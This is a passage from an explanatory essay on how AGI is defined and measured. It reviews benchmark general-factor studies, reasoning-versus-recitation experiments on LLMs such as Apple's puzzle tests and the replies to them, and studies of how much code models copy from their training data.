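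A general factor doesn't prove that the brain has a single general capacity. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests would also correlate if each drew on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the same method to LLMs, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. He had complete results for 19 of the models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. All the correlations between these five benchmarks were positive, and the first component accounted for 90% of the total variation in standardised scores.

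Part of this is because newer models are better at everything, but the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance after Krakauer removed the trend over time. When he compared models released close together, the share was 92% for those from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% for those from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to laboratories starting to specialise, and concludes that AI is moving away from a single general factor towards more varied abilities.

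The general factor is well supported, but the evidence that it fell is weak, because each of the two periods has only seven models with complete results. In a later period, after reasoning models appeared, a second factor seemed to emerge on four of the benchmarks, but that comparison had just four models, too few for a significance test. Where Krakauer could run a test, he shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see what chance would produce, and the second factor was never statistically significant. The fall could also be a result of high scores. Once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers correlations.

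Even a strong general factor is weak evidence on whether models are close to AGI. It describes how closely scores on different benchmarks correlate, not how high they are, so a group of models that all score poorly could have one. It also doesn't show that learning one skill gives a model another. If a developer with more money trains on more mathematics, code and science, its model will beat its rivals at all three even if none of the skills carries over to the others. The result does mean that a model's rank on one of the five benchmarks is a fair guide to its rank on the others. It can't be extended to long-term memory or a year of office work, which none of the benchmarks tests.

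### Is generality always relative?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is an AGI" is an incomplete statement, like "this town is to the left". He writes the complete version as $\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T},\mu,\Pi,B)$, where $A$ is the system, $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of tasks, $\mu$ is how often each task comes up, $\Pi$ is the scoring rule, and $B$ is the budget of computing, time and tools. The system has to satisfy nine conditions. The most important, breadth, is that it reaches a score of $\theta$ on nearly all tasks:

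$$P_{\tau\sim\mu}\big(\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the share of failures the definition allows. The proof that this is relative is short. Take one task the system does well and one it fails. If only the first ever comes up, the system passes, and if only the second does, it fails. The same goes for people, who would fail if every task were multiplying twenty-digit numbers in their heads.

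Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can turn a pass into a fail. His proof adds more of a task that the system fails, and it only works in general if the added share is larger than $\delta$. Say a system fails 4% of tasks and the definition allows 10%. To push it over the limit, the failed task has to make up a further $\eta$ of the mix, where

$$0.04(1-\eta)+\eta > 0.10$$

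which gives $\eta$ above 6.25%. An office in which one task in sixteen had been replaced would notice the difference. The change can be tiny only if the system was already close to the limit or the definition allows almost no failures.

His last result is that no program can correctly decide from a description alone, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out such a program for every non-trivial property of what programs do. A tester doesn't need a method that works for all possible systems, and can instead run the system in question on a finite list of tasks with a time limit.

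The argument therefore rules out unqualified claims that a model is an AGI, and unqualified denials too. It doesn't settle whether the tasks should include, say, physical work or remembering last week, which people can still disagree about after stating their terms. It also doesn't undermine a forecast that names its test. Dhar and colleagues accept this relativity and suggest measuring average performance over a stated range of tasks, without assuming a hidden quantity called intelligence. They add that the average isn't enough. If two systems each succeed at 80% of tasks, but one fails only the hardest and the other fails easy ones unpredictably, it is much easier to know when to trust the first.

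### The AI effect and moving standards

Enthusiasts often complain that sceptics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. People regarded playing chess, reading printed text and recognising speech as signs of intelligence until computers could do them, and afterwards called them mere computation. This pattern is now known as the AI effect, and a popular summary of it, credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" of the field.

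The reply is that it can be right to drop a test. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to people's body language. Hans couldn't find the answer when the questioner didn't know it. People could conclude that his hoof-tapping was poor evidence of arithmetic without changing what they meant by arithmetic. Chess was similar. Before Deep Blue, everyone who played at championship level could also hold a conversation and run a household, so it was reasonable to take great chess as a sign of wider ability. Deep Blue played at that level but could do neither.

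This reply doesn't justify every change of standard. Machines now translate well partly because they have picked up the world knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought translation required, so it would be unfair to stop counting translation as evidence of that knowledge just because a machine succeeded. A critic who drops a test should be able to say which ability it was supposed to indicate, and name another task that shows machines still lack it.

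Standards have also become easier for machines to meet. Simon's forecast was about any work a man can do. According to Scientific American, AGI later came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. One proposed test, attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A system could score 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard without being able to do this.

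### How a 2026 frontier model compares

Two technology executives suggested that AGI had arrived, but didn't say which definition they meant. AGI Society then examined GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It found evidence on some of the proposed tests, but nobody had tried others on Astra. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

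| Definition | Verdict on a 2026 frontier model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game, five-minute version | Meets | Interrogators already took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time in 2025 |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Undecided | There is no pass mark, and nobody can compute the score |
| OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" | Undecided, but probably fails | By OpenAI's figures, Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; there is no agreed way to count "most" work |
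| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Undecided | Astra does well on unfamiliar games, but there is no pass mark and its training experience is unknown |
| *Levels of AGI*: emerging | Meets | The 2023 version of ChatGPT already did |
| *Levels of AGI*: competent | Undecided | There is no agreed list of tasks |
| Scorecard of Hendrycks and colleagues | Undecided | There is no published score; GPT-5 failed with 57 out of 100 |

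## From 2020 to 2025: language models and the dispute over reasoning

Before 2020, developers usually had to train a neural network further for each new task, as the Stanford researchers did to teach theirs to tell skin cancers from harmless growths. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that year, could attempt many language tasks without further training.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable language model before it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that adapting an earlier model to a task typically took thousands of examples and a separate round of training. With GPT-3, they instead put worked examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by the case they wanted solved. For example, a prompt might list some English words with their French equivalents and end with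 one more English word, which the model would translate. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and it changes none of the model's parameters.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat that of every specially trained system that, like GPT-3, couldn't look anything up. GPT-3 did much worse on some reading-comprehension tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

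Given examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, three-digit numbers about 80% of the time and five-digit numbers about 9% of the time. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model was not simply looking up the answers. But it wasn't reliably carrying out the addition procedure taught in school either. If its only errors had been independent slips at each digit, an accuracy of 80% on three-digit numbers would imply about 69% on five-digit numbers, not 9%.

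Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it met in training. Ten pairs of English and French words can't teach anybody French, so in translation the examples mostly show which task the user wants. But GPT-3 could also use a made-up word sensibly after seeing one definition, which is closer to learning. Either way, one trained network now did work that had previously taken dozens, and critics could no longer object, as they could with AlphaGo, that it did only one thing.

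### What scaling laws predict

OpenAI built such a large model partly because of a regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues there had measured. A model's loss is its average penalty per token for giving the correct next token a low probability, and it falls along a smooth curve as parameters, training text and computing grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this version of the scaling law:

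$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. For GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.00. DeepMind's Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.94. Developers concluded that they had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on.

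A laboratory can use such a curve to estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. The curve also shows how quickly returns diminish, since halving the second term takes nearly eight times as many parameters and halving the third takes about twelve times as much text. But it doesn't show what abilities a model gains when its loss falls from 2.00 to 1.94. And because researchers measure the loss on text much like the training text, the curve gives no direct information about performance on tasks very different from that text.

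Gradual improvement at predicting single tokens can also produce sudden jumps in success on whole tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 61% of the time. Someone who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no progress until the success rate rose sharply.

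### Two arguments of 2023 that AGI was near or here

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research had early access to GPT-4, and in March 2023 they published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They tested the model on problems from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and everyday life. They asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that nothing fell over, and it suggested laying the eggs out in a grid on the book. They had it draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for scientific diagrams. When they deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore them, it put the horn on the head. They concluded that it was reasonable to view GPT-4 as an early, still incomplete version of AGI.

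The unicorn test was clever because the edited code was very unlikely to be on the web, but most of the paper lacked controls. The researchers picked the prompts themselves, often reported a single conversation, and seldom compared the answers with those of people on the same questions. They didn't know what was in the training data, and outsiders couldn't repeat the work because OpenAI never released the version they had tested. Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their approach was informal and might not meet scientific standards. The paper is good evidence that GPT-4 could do a surprising range of things at least once, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4 could do them.

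It also reported failures. On sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 was right only 58% of the time when it had to answer at once. When the researchers told it to write out the steps first, it got them all right, even with numbers up to 40.

That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that the leading models already had the most important part of AGI, generality. These models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and sometimes with images, and learn from instructions in a prompt. They compared the models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

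Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right about breadth, and they conceded that the models had many flaws, but their comparison with ENIAC has a weak point. Engineers knew from ENIAC's design that it could run any program that fitted in its memory, whereas nobody can tell from an LLM's design how wide its abilities are. The case for an LLM's generality therefore depends on tests, and the tests of 2023 mostly used material similar to the training data.

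### Changing familiar tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) altered 11 familiar tasks so that the usual answer would be wrong but the method still applied. One was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 10 comes right after 8. The sum of 45 and 36 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, because 5 and 6 make eleven, which is one nine and two, so one writes 2 and carries 1. Web text contains far more arithmetic in base 10 than in base 9, but anyone who understands carrying can do both.

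The models included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, the strongest of their day. They did substantially worse on the altered tasks, even when they wrote out their steps, but still did better than chance in most cases. The researchers also asked simple questions to check whether a model had understood the altered condition. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly and still did worse on the task itself, so misunderstanding the condition doesn't fully explain its failures. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) took the results to mean that models have some abstract ability but often rely on narrow procedures tied to a familiar setting.

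People would do worse in base 9 too, at least under time pressure, so a gap alone doesn't show that a model is reciting. But a person with paper and enough time would make few mistakes, and the models of 2023 could also write out their work. These results fit a mix of general procedures and ones specific to base 10 better than they fit pure recitation or full competence.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made smaller changes to GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, many of which may have leaked into training data. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, for a total of 5,000. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

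Another test added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted these five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. The paper concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data.

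The first of these results has held up badly. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models for *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. A model's score on the originals depends on only 100 questions, so at 80% accuracy it has a standard error of about four points, and a drop of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Using a statistical model that allowed for some templates being harder than others, Długosz and colleagues found a significant change in only 8 of the 20 models.

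They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers on average, contrary to the original paper's claim. When they allowed for this, the drop was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight remaining cases. One small model, phi-2, stopped showing the drop when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had understood the problems and miscalculated. Just two models showed a drop for which Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except learned patterns. But a drop that fails a significance test may still be real, and they didn't rerun the test that added irrelevant sentences, which had produced the largest effects. The models they tested were also all small, with under 30 billion parameters.

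Later work supports the finding about irrelevant sentences. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) generated problems with a controlled number of distracting statements. Errors increased steadily with that number, and increased faster on problems that needed more steps. Training on problems with many distractions made models more robust, even on kinds of problem outside the training set, so this weakness depends at least partly on what a model was trained on. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the base-9 or GSM-Symbolic tests on the leading models of 2026, and the scores from 2023 and 2024 shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

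Language models can both memorise text and learn the patterns behind it, so "reasoning or reciting" is also too simple a choice. Most LLMs can count from 1 to 1,000. That text is certainly on the web, but a model that has learned how counting works doesn't need to have seen it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's loss, or prediction error, on a passage with the lowest loss it reaches when the passage is left out of training. If the loss is 0.5 without the passage and 0.2 with it, the memorisation score is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5, or 0.6. If the model does just as well without the passage, the score is zero, even if it reproduces the text perfectly. In the paper's experiments, on open models with up to 13 billion parameters, common measures greatly overstated memorisation. But the models also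 couldn't learn a language as well as possible without memorising some of its strings, so evidence of either memorisation or learning isn't evidence against the other.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known paper in the dispute, *The Illusion of Thinking*, appeared in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

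The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. Each had up to 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, with far fewer tokens. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, around eight discs for the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that size the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left.

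Two further results seemed especially damaging. Models did no better when the prompt included the solution method, so that they only had to follow it. Claude could also make the 31 moves for a five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues thought this was probably because River Crossing puzzles of that size are rarer on the web. They concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

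### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment he wrote largely with the model Claude Opus. His decisive objection was that Apple had kept the boat at three places while increasing the number of pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. The models had therefore lost marks for not solving puzzles that have no solution. Apple withdrew those cases in a revised version, but replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

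Lawsen's other main objection was that long solutions don't fit within a model's output limit. He estimated that each move takes ten tokens. The last two columns of the table show how often a model would get every move right if its accuracy on each move were 99% or 99.9% and its errors were independent.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | All correct at 99% per move | All correct at 99.9% per move |
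|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Fifteen discs would take five times the 64,000 tokens available, so failure there can't show whether a model can reason. But ten discs fit easily, and eight take only 4% of the allowance. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models cut their answers short because they predicted the answers would be too long. That does happen, but it can't explain most of the failures in Apple's tests, because with eight discs the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255, well before length could be a problem.

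He also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials. A bigger problem is that many textbooks and websites contain this program, so a model could reproduce it without working anything out.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. It still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved discs back and forth without finishing.

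The results for River Crossing were very different. On solvable versions, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat that held four, and it had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed to solve. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of crossings work. Apple's River Crossing result was therefore specific to particular models, and the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

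The table suggests a simpler explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the puzzle's size, would usually solve the puzzle with five discs but rarely with eight. Its performance would seem to collapse even though its accuracy per move hadn't changed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by numbering ten discs in random order, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and asking models for the first part of the solution. As the number of moves increased, accuracy fell along the curve expected from an accumulation of small random errors.

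Apple had an answer to part of this. LLMs normally choose each token partly at random, but R1 collapsed at eight discs even when the researchers switched the randomness off. That rules out unlucky sampling, though a model can still make occasional mistakes without randomness. Apple also observed that Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10, which is harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. Accumulated mistakes probably explain most of the collapse, but not all of it. They also explain why including the method in the prompt didn't help, since the models' trouble was in carrying it out.

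If the errors are slips in execution, checking each move should remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested this on the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave an LLM the general strategy, asked for each move in a separate call, and chose the move by a vote among repeated calls. It completed the puzzle without a mistake. This is strong evidence that a harness can remove execution errors, but weak evidence about reasoning, because people had supplied the strategy and divided up the work.

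Newer models haven't ended the argument. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still dropped sharply beyond some level of difficulty, often by more than 50%, and doing better on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others. They assumed that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so they took the sharp drops as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But by their own formula, a system that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes an $L$-step solution with probability $p^L$, which falls steeply as $L$ grows for any system that is less than perfect at each step. The failure to carry over is stronger evidence of shortcuts, since we wouldn't expect it from accumulating errors alone.

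### What researchers expected

Before Apple's paper, many AI researchers already doubted that bigger models would be enough to reach AGI. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

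*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) set this result against the views of company heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI had just written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said AGI could come as early as 2026. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with the academics. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt pointed out that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge had a less cynical explanation, that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies.

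The survey doesn't show that three-quarters of researchers thought AGI was far away, because a respondent could consider scaling insufficient and still expect the missing idea within five years. The phrase "current approaches" was also vague. Reinforcement learning on reasoning had been in commercial models for only about six months, so respondents might have counted it as either a current approach or a new one. The respondents were also volunteers, so they may not have been typical.

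### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models routinely work through problems in steps, which had helped GPT-4 with small sums. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had shown that LLMs solve more problems when the examples in the prompt include intermediate steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to write such steps without being asked. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, in a single try, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have trained on them and must have generalised at least within competition mathematics. OpenAI's o3 also did far better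 than earlier models on Chollet's ARC puzzles.

It was less clear what the extra training had added. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training, giving each many attempts at every problem. The reasoning models solved more problems on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many or more. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose reliably among methods it already has. That is still a large practical gain, because a correct answer among 200 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one is correct.

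Shojaee and colleagues found the same on an older mathematics benchmark when both kinds of model had the same number of tokens. But the reasoning models did better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and clearly better on medium-sized puzzles. The newer tests may be harder, so reasoning helps more, or the older ones may have leaked into the training data of both kinds of model. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower, which suggests a leak.

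By the end of 2025, few people disputed that writing out steps let models solve problems they had previously failed, but there was still disagreement about whether this skill would carry over to work without a checkable answer.

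## Code models from 2021 to 2026: how much is copied

Developers train reasoning models heavily on programming, and the web holds an enormous amount of finished code. A model that writes a working program could therefore be using a skill that generalises or reproducing code it memorised.

People who call a piece of code "new" may mean that its text appears nowhere else, that it is a new program built from known designs, or that it contains an algorithm or design nobody had thought of. Most professional programming produces new programs from known designs. A booking system for a dental practice, for example, may share no long passage with any other program and still work like many other booking systems. The Claude C Compiler, which AI agents wrote in 2026, is a much larger program in a well-understood category, while systems for algorithm discovery are built to find new methods. Comparing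 texts can show whether the wording is new, but not whether a model has copied and reworded the logic or whether the design is original.

### GitHub's count of recitations

In 2021 GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code, introduced Copilot, which suggests the next lines as someone types. It ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on public code. GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial with nearly 300 employees to see how often Copilot quoted its training code.

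An automatic filter found 473 suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 words or symbols (about six lines) with the training code. A researcher then sorted these by hand. Removing near-repeats left 185, of which 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the obvious way of doing a simple job. The other 41 were real recitations, about one for every ten weeks in which an employee used Copilot for Python.

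All 41 passages appeared in at least ten different training files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. One of them, a standard software licence, appeared over 700,000 times. Copilot mostly reproduced passages at the top of a nearly empty file, where it had little context. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, found a similar pattern when they trained six small code models further on 25 recent Python projects. They gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. The models memorised frequent and predictable passages most, and larger models memorised more.

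Current models are far larger than the one behind the first Copilot, so its rate of one recitation in ten weeks may not apply to them. GitHub also had a commercial interest in a low number, though it published the flagged passages so that others could sort them differently. The filter would miss a copied passage if Copilot had changed all the variable names.

### How containment works

Later researchers wanted a measure of overlap for whole programs. Containment is the share of short token sequences in generated code that also occur in a given reference program. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, a study from Meta, used sequences of 12 tokens:

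$$\text{containment}=\frac{|G_{12}\cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}$$

Here $G_{12}$ is the collection of all 12-token windows in the generated code, and $R_{12}$ is the same for the reference program. The windows overlap, so a generated file of 100 tokens has 89 of them, starting at tokens 1 through 89. Suppose the model copied one run of 40 tokens and nothing else matches. That run contains 29 windows, so containment is 29/89, or about 33%.

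If the model had renamed a variable that occurs at least once in every 12 tokens of the run, a comparison that uses variable names as written would find a mismatch in every window. Containment would fall to zero even though the logic is the same. Replacing all names with one placeholder avoids this, but then more passages match by accident. So although high containment is strong evidence of copying, low containment is much weaker evidence that the code is original.

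### Rebuilding 186 projects

Ding and colleagues started from 186 public software projects with a median length of about 7,400 lines. For each one, a software engineer working with an LLM wrote a specification of what the program should do and a new set of tests. An agent then received the specification and an empty folder. It had four hours and could not use the internet or see the tests, and it succeeded only if its program passed every test. Each of thirteen models attempted every project four times. The researchers measured containment on one attempt per model and project.

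The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Projects fully solved | Highest containment | Projects above 50% | Projects above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.77% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.38% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.35% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.49% | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 22.60% | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 11.09% | 0 | 0 |
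| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.87% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.52% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.34% | 0 | 0 |

Three Claude models each reproduced much of the original text in 24 to 30 projects. The specifications did not force this overlap, because GPT-5.6 Sol worked from the same ones and never reproduced more than 14.35% of a project's text. The Claude models must therefore have memorised long stretches of some projects. Sol's result also shows that a model can build most of these programs without reproducing much of the original text.

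Copying seems to have brought little or no gain, and a long program recalled almost perfectly can still fail because of one wrong line. Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower on its high-overlap projects than on its others, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. With so few high-overlap projects, chance alone would often produce a gap of ten points. Even if Opus 5's gap is real, leaving out its 25 high-overlap projects would lower its overall score only from 67.7% to about 66%.

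This comparison isn't conclusive, because the memorised projects may have been harder than the rest. If so, memory could have helped a good deal while only raising the model's success rate on them to the average. To settle the question, researchers would need to train a second copy of the same model without those projects.

The researchers also compared each program with only one reference, the original project. Popular software usually has modified copies, translations into other programming languages and rivals that do the same job, and a model could have taken passages from any of them. Sol's 14.35% is an upper limit only for its overlap with the originals, and its overlap with everything it trained on could be higher. Meta makes Muse Spark, which had the lowest maximum of the 13 models, so it would be useful for researchers without a product in the comparison to repeat the study.

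### Copied logic in new words

Suppose a company's program gives a 7% discount on orders above €140, except in the week before Christmas. If a model is given only the function's name, `loyalty_discount`, and writes a function with exactly those rules, it almost certainly copied them from its training data, even if the code is worded differently. But if the function sorts a list of names, matching behaviour isn't evidence of copying, because any competent programmer's version would behave the same way.

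*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases by comparing two versions of the same model. The target version had trained on a particular set of code, and the reference version was a copy saved before that training. Both received the first line of a function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, then wrote the rest of the function. A coding agent devised ten varied inputs and ran the original function and both new ones on each. It compared the values they returned, the errors they raised and any files they wrote.

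A function counted as functionally memorised if the target model's version matched the original on at least 80% of the inputs, the reference model's version didn't, and the target's wording was too different for a standard text comparison to flag. In one case, a model with 32 billion parameters reproduced hard-coded rules from its training data in restructured code that matched the original on 80% of inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none.

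The study covered four open models and five programming languages. From most of the data sets, the researchers drew 5,000 functions that another LLM had judged to contain meaningful logic, such as business rules. Between 0.3% and 3.4% were functionally memorised, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% that a target model, but not the reference model, reproduced nearly word for word. Text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that the execution tests flagged. Like Copilot's recitations, functional memorisation was associated with repetition, in this case many variants of the same logic in the training data.

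So a low containment score cannot rule out copied logic, including for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the models that Meeus and colleagues tested, though, copied logic affected only a few functions in a hundred, even with the original's preceding lines as a cue. That estimate could be too low, because some reference versions had already been trained on part of the code, which hides memorisation. It could also be too high, because the target versions had more training overall, and some may have matched the original through better programming ability. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, had rates 20 to 70% higher than the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, so the results may understate the problem in the leading commercial models. Outsiders can't run this test on those models, because it requires the training data and an earlier version of the model.

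### Small changes to the task

*Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tests for memorisation by altering a task slightly in five steps, paraphrasing the instructions or renaming variables a little more each time, and asking the model for several answers at each step. Sensitivity is the largest drop in answer quality from one step to the next. If the quality scores are 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.38, the sensitivity is 0.45, the drop from 0.86 to 0.41. The idea is that a memorised answer depends on the exact wording of the task, so its quality should fall suddenly, while a general skill should decline gradually.

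The researchers tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. Most models scored below 0.4 on most tests of writing code, but StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems. StarCoder's training data included APPS, which suggests that the method can detect memorisation. But the training data also included another of the benchmarks, CodeContest, and StarCoder's score there did not stand out in the same way.

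Sensitivity was surprisingly low for Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that many researchers suspected had leaked into training data. It was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to fix these kinds of bug in general, or may have seen so many copies of the same bug that they tolerate small changes to it. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, since a model may fail an altered problem because it never learned the subject well. The scores are useful for finding suspicious benchmarks, but they can't measure how much of a model's success comes from memory.

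Even an algorithm that appears in thousands of public projects can be hard for a model to reproduce. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, distinguish reciting stored text from retrieving a known algorithm, which means rebuilding it in the form the task requires. They asked 15 models, nearly all with 7 to 34 billion parameters, to write 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. On average, 41.2% of the programs gave the right output. For the same model and algorithm, the success rate could fall by more than ten percentage points when a network of points was given as a grid of numbers instead of a list of connections. The models had presumably seen these algorithms many times, but what they had learned was partly tied to a particular form. Much larger models may be less affected.

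### How contamination undid SWE-bench Verified

For about two years, AI companies used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of programming ability. It has 500 problems from public Python projects, which OpenAI had experts select from a larger set in 2024 to exclude unfair ones. The model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and its change must pass tests it can't see. But the original fixes and the projects' release notes are public.

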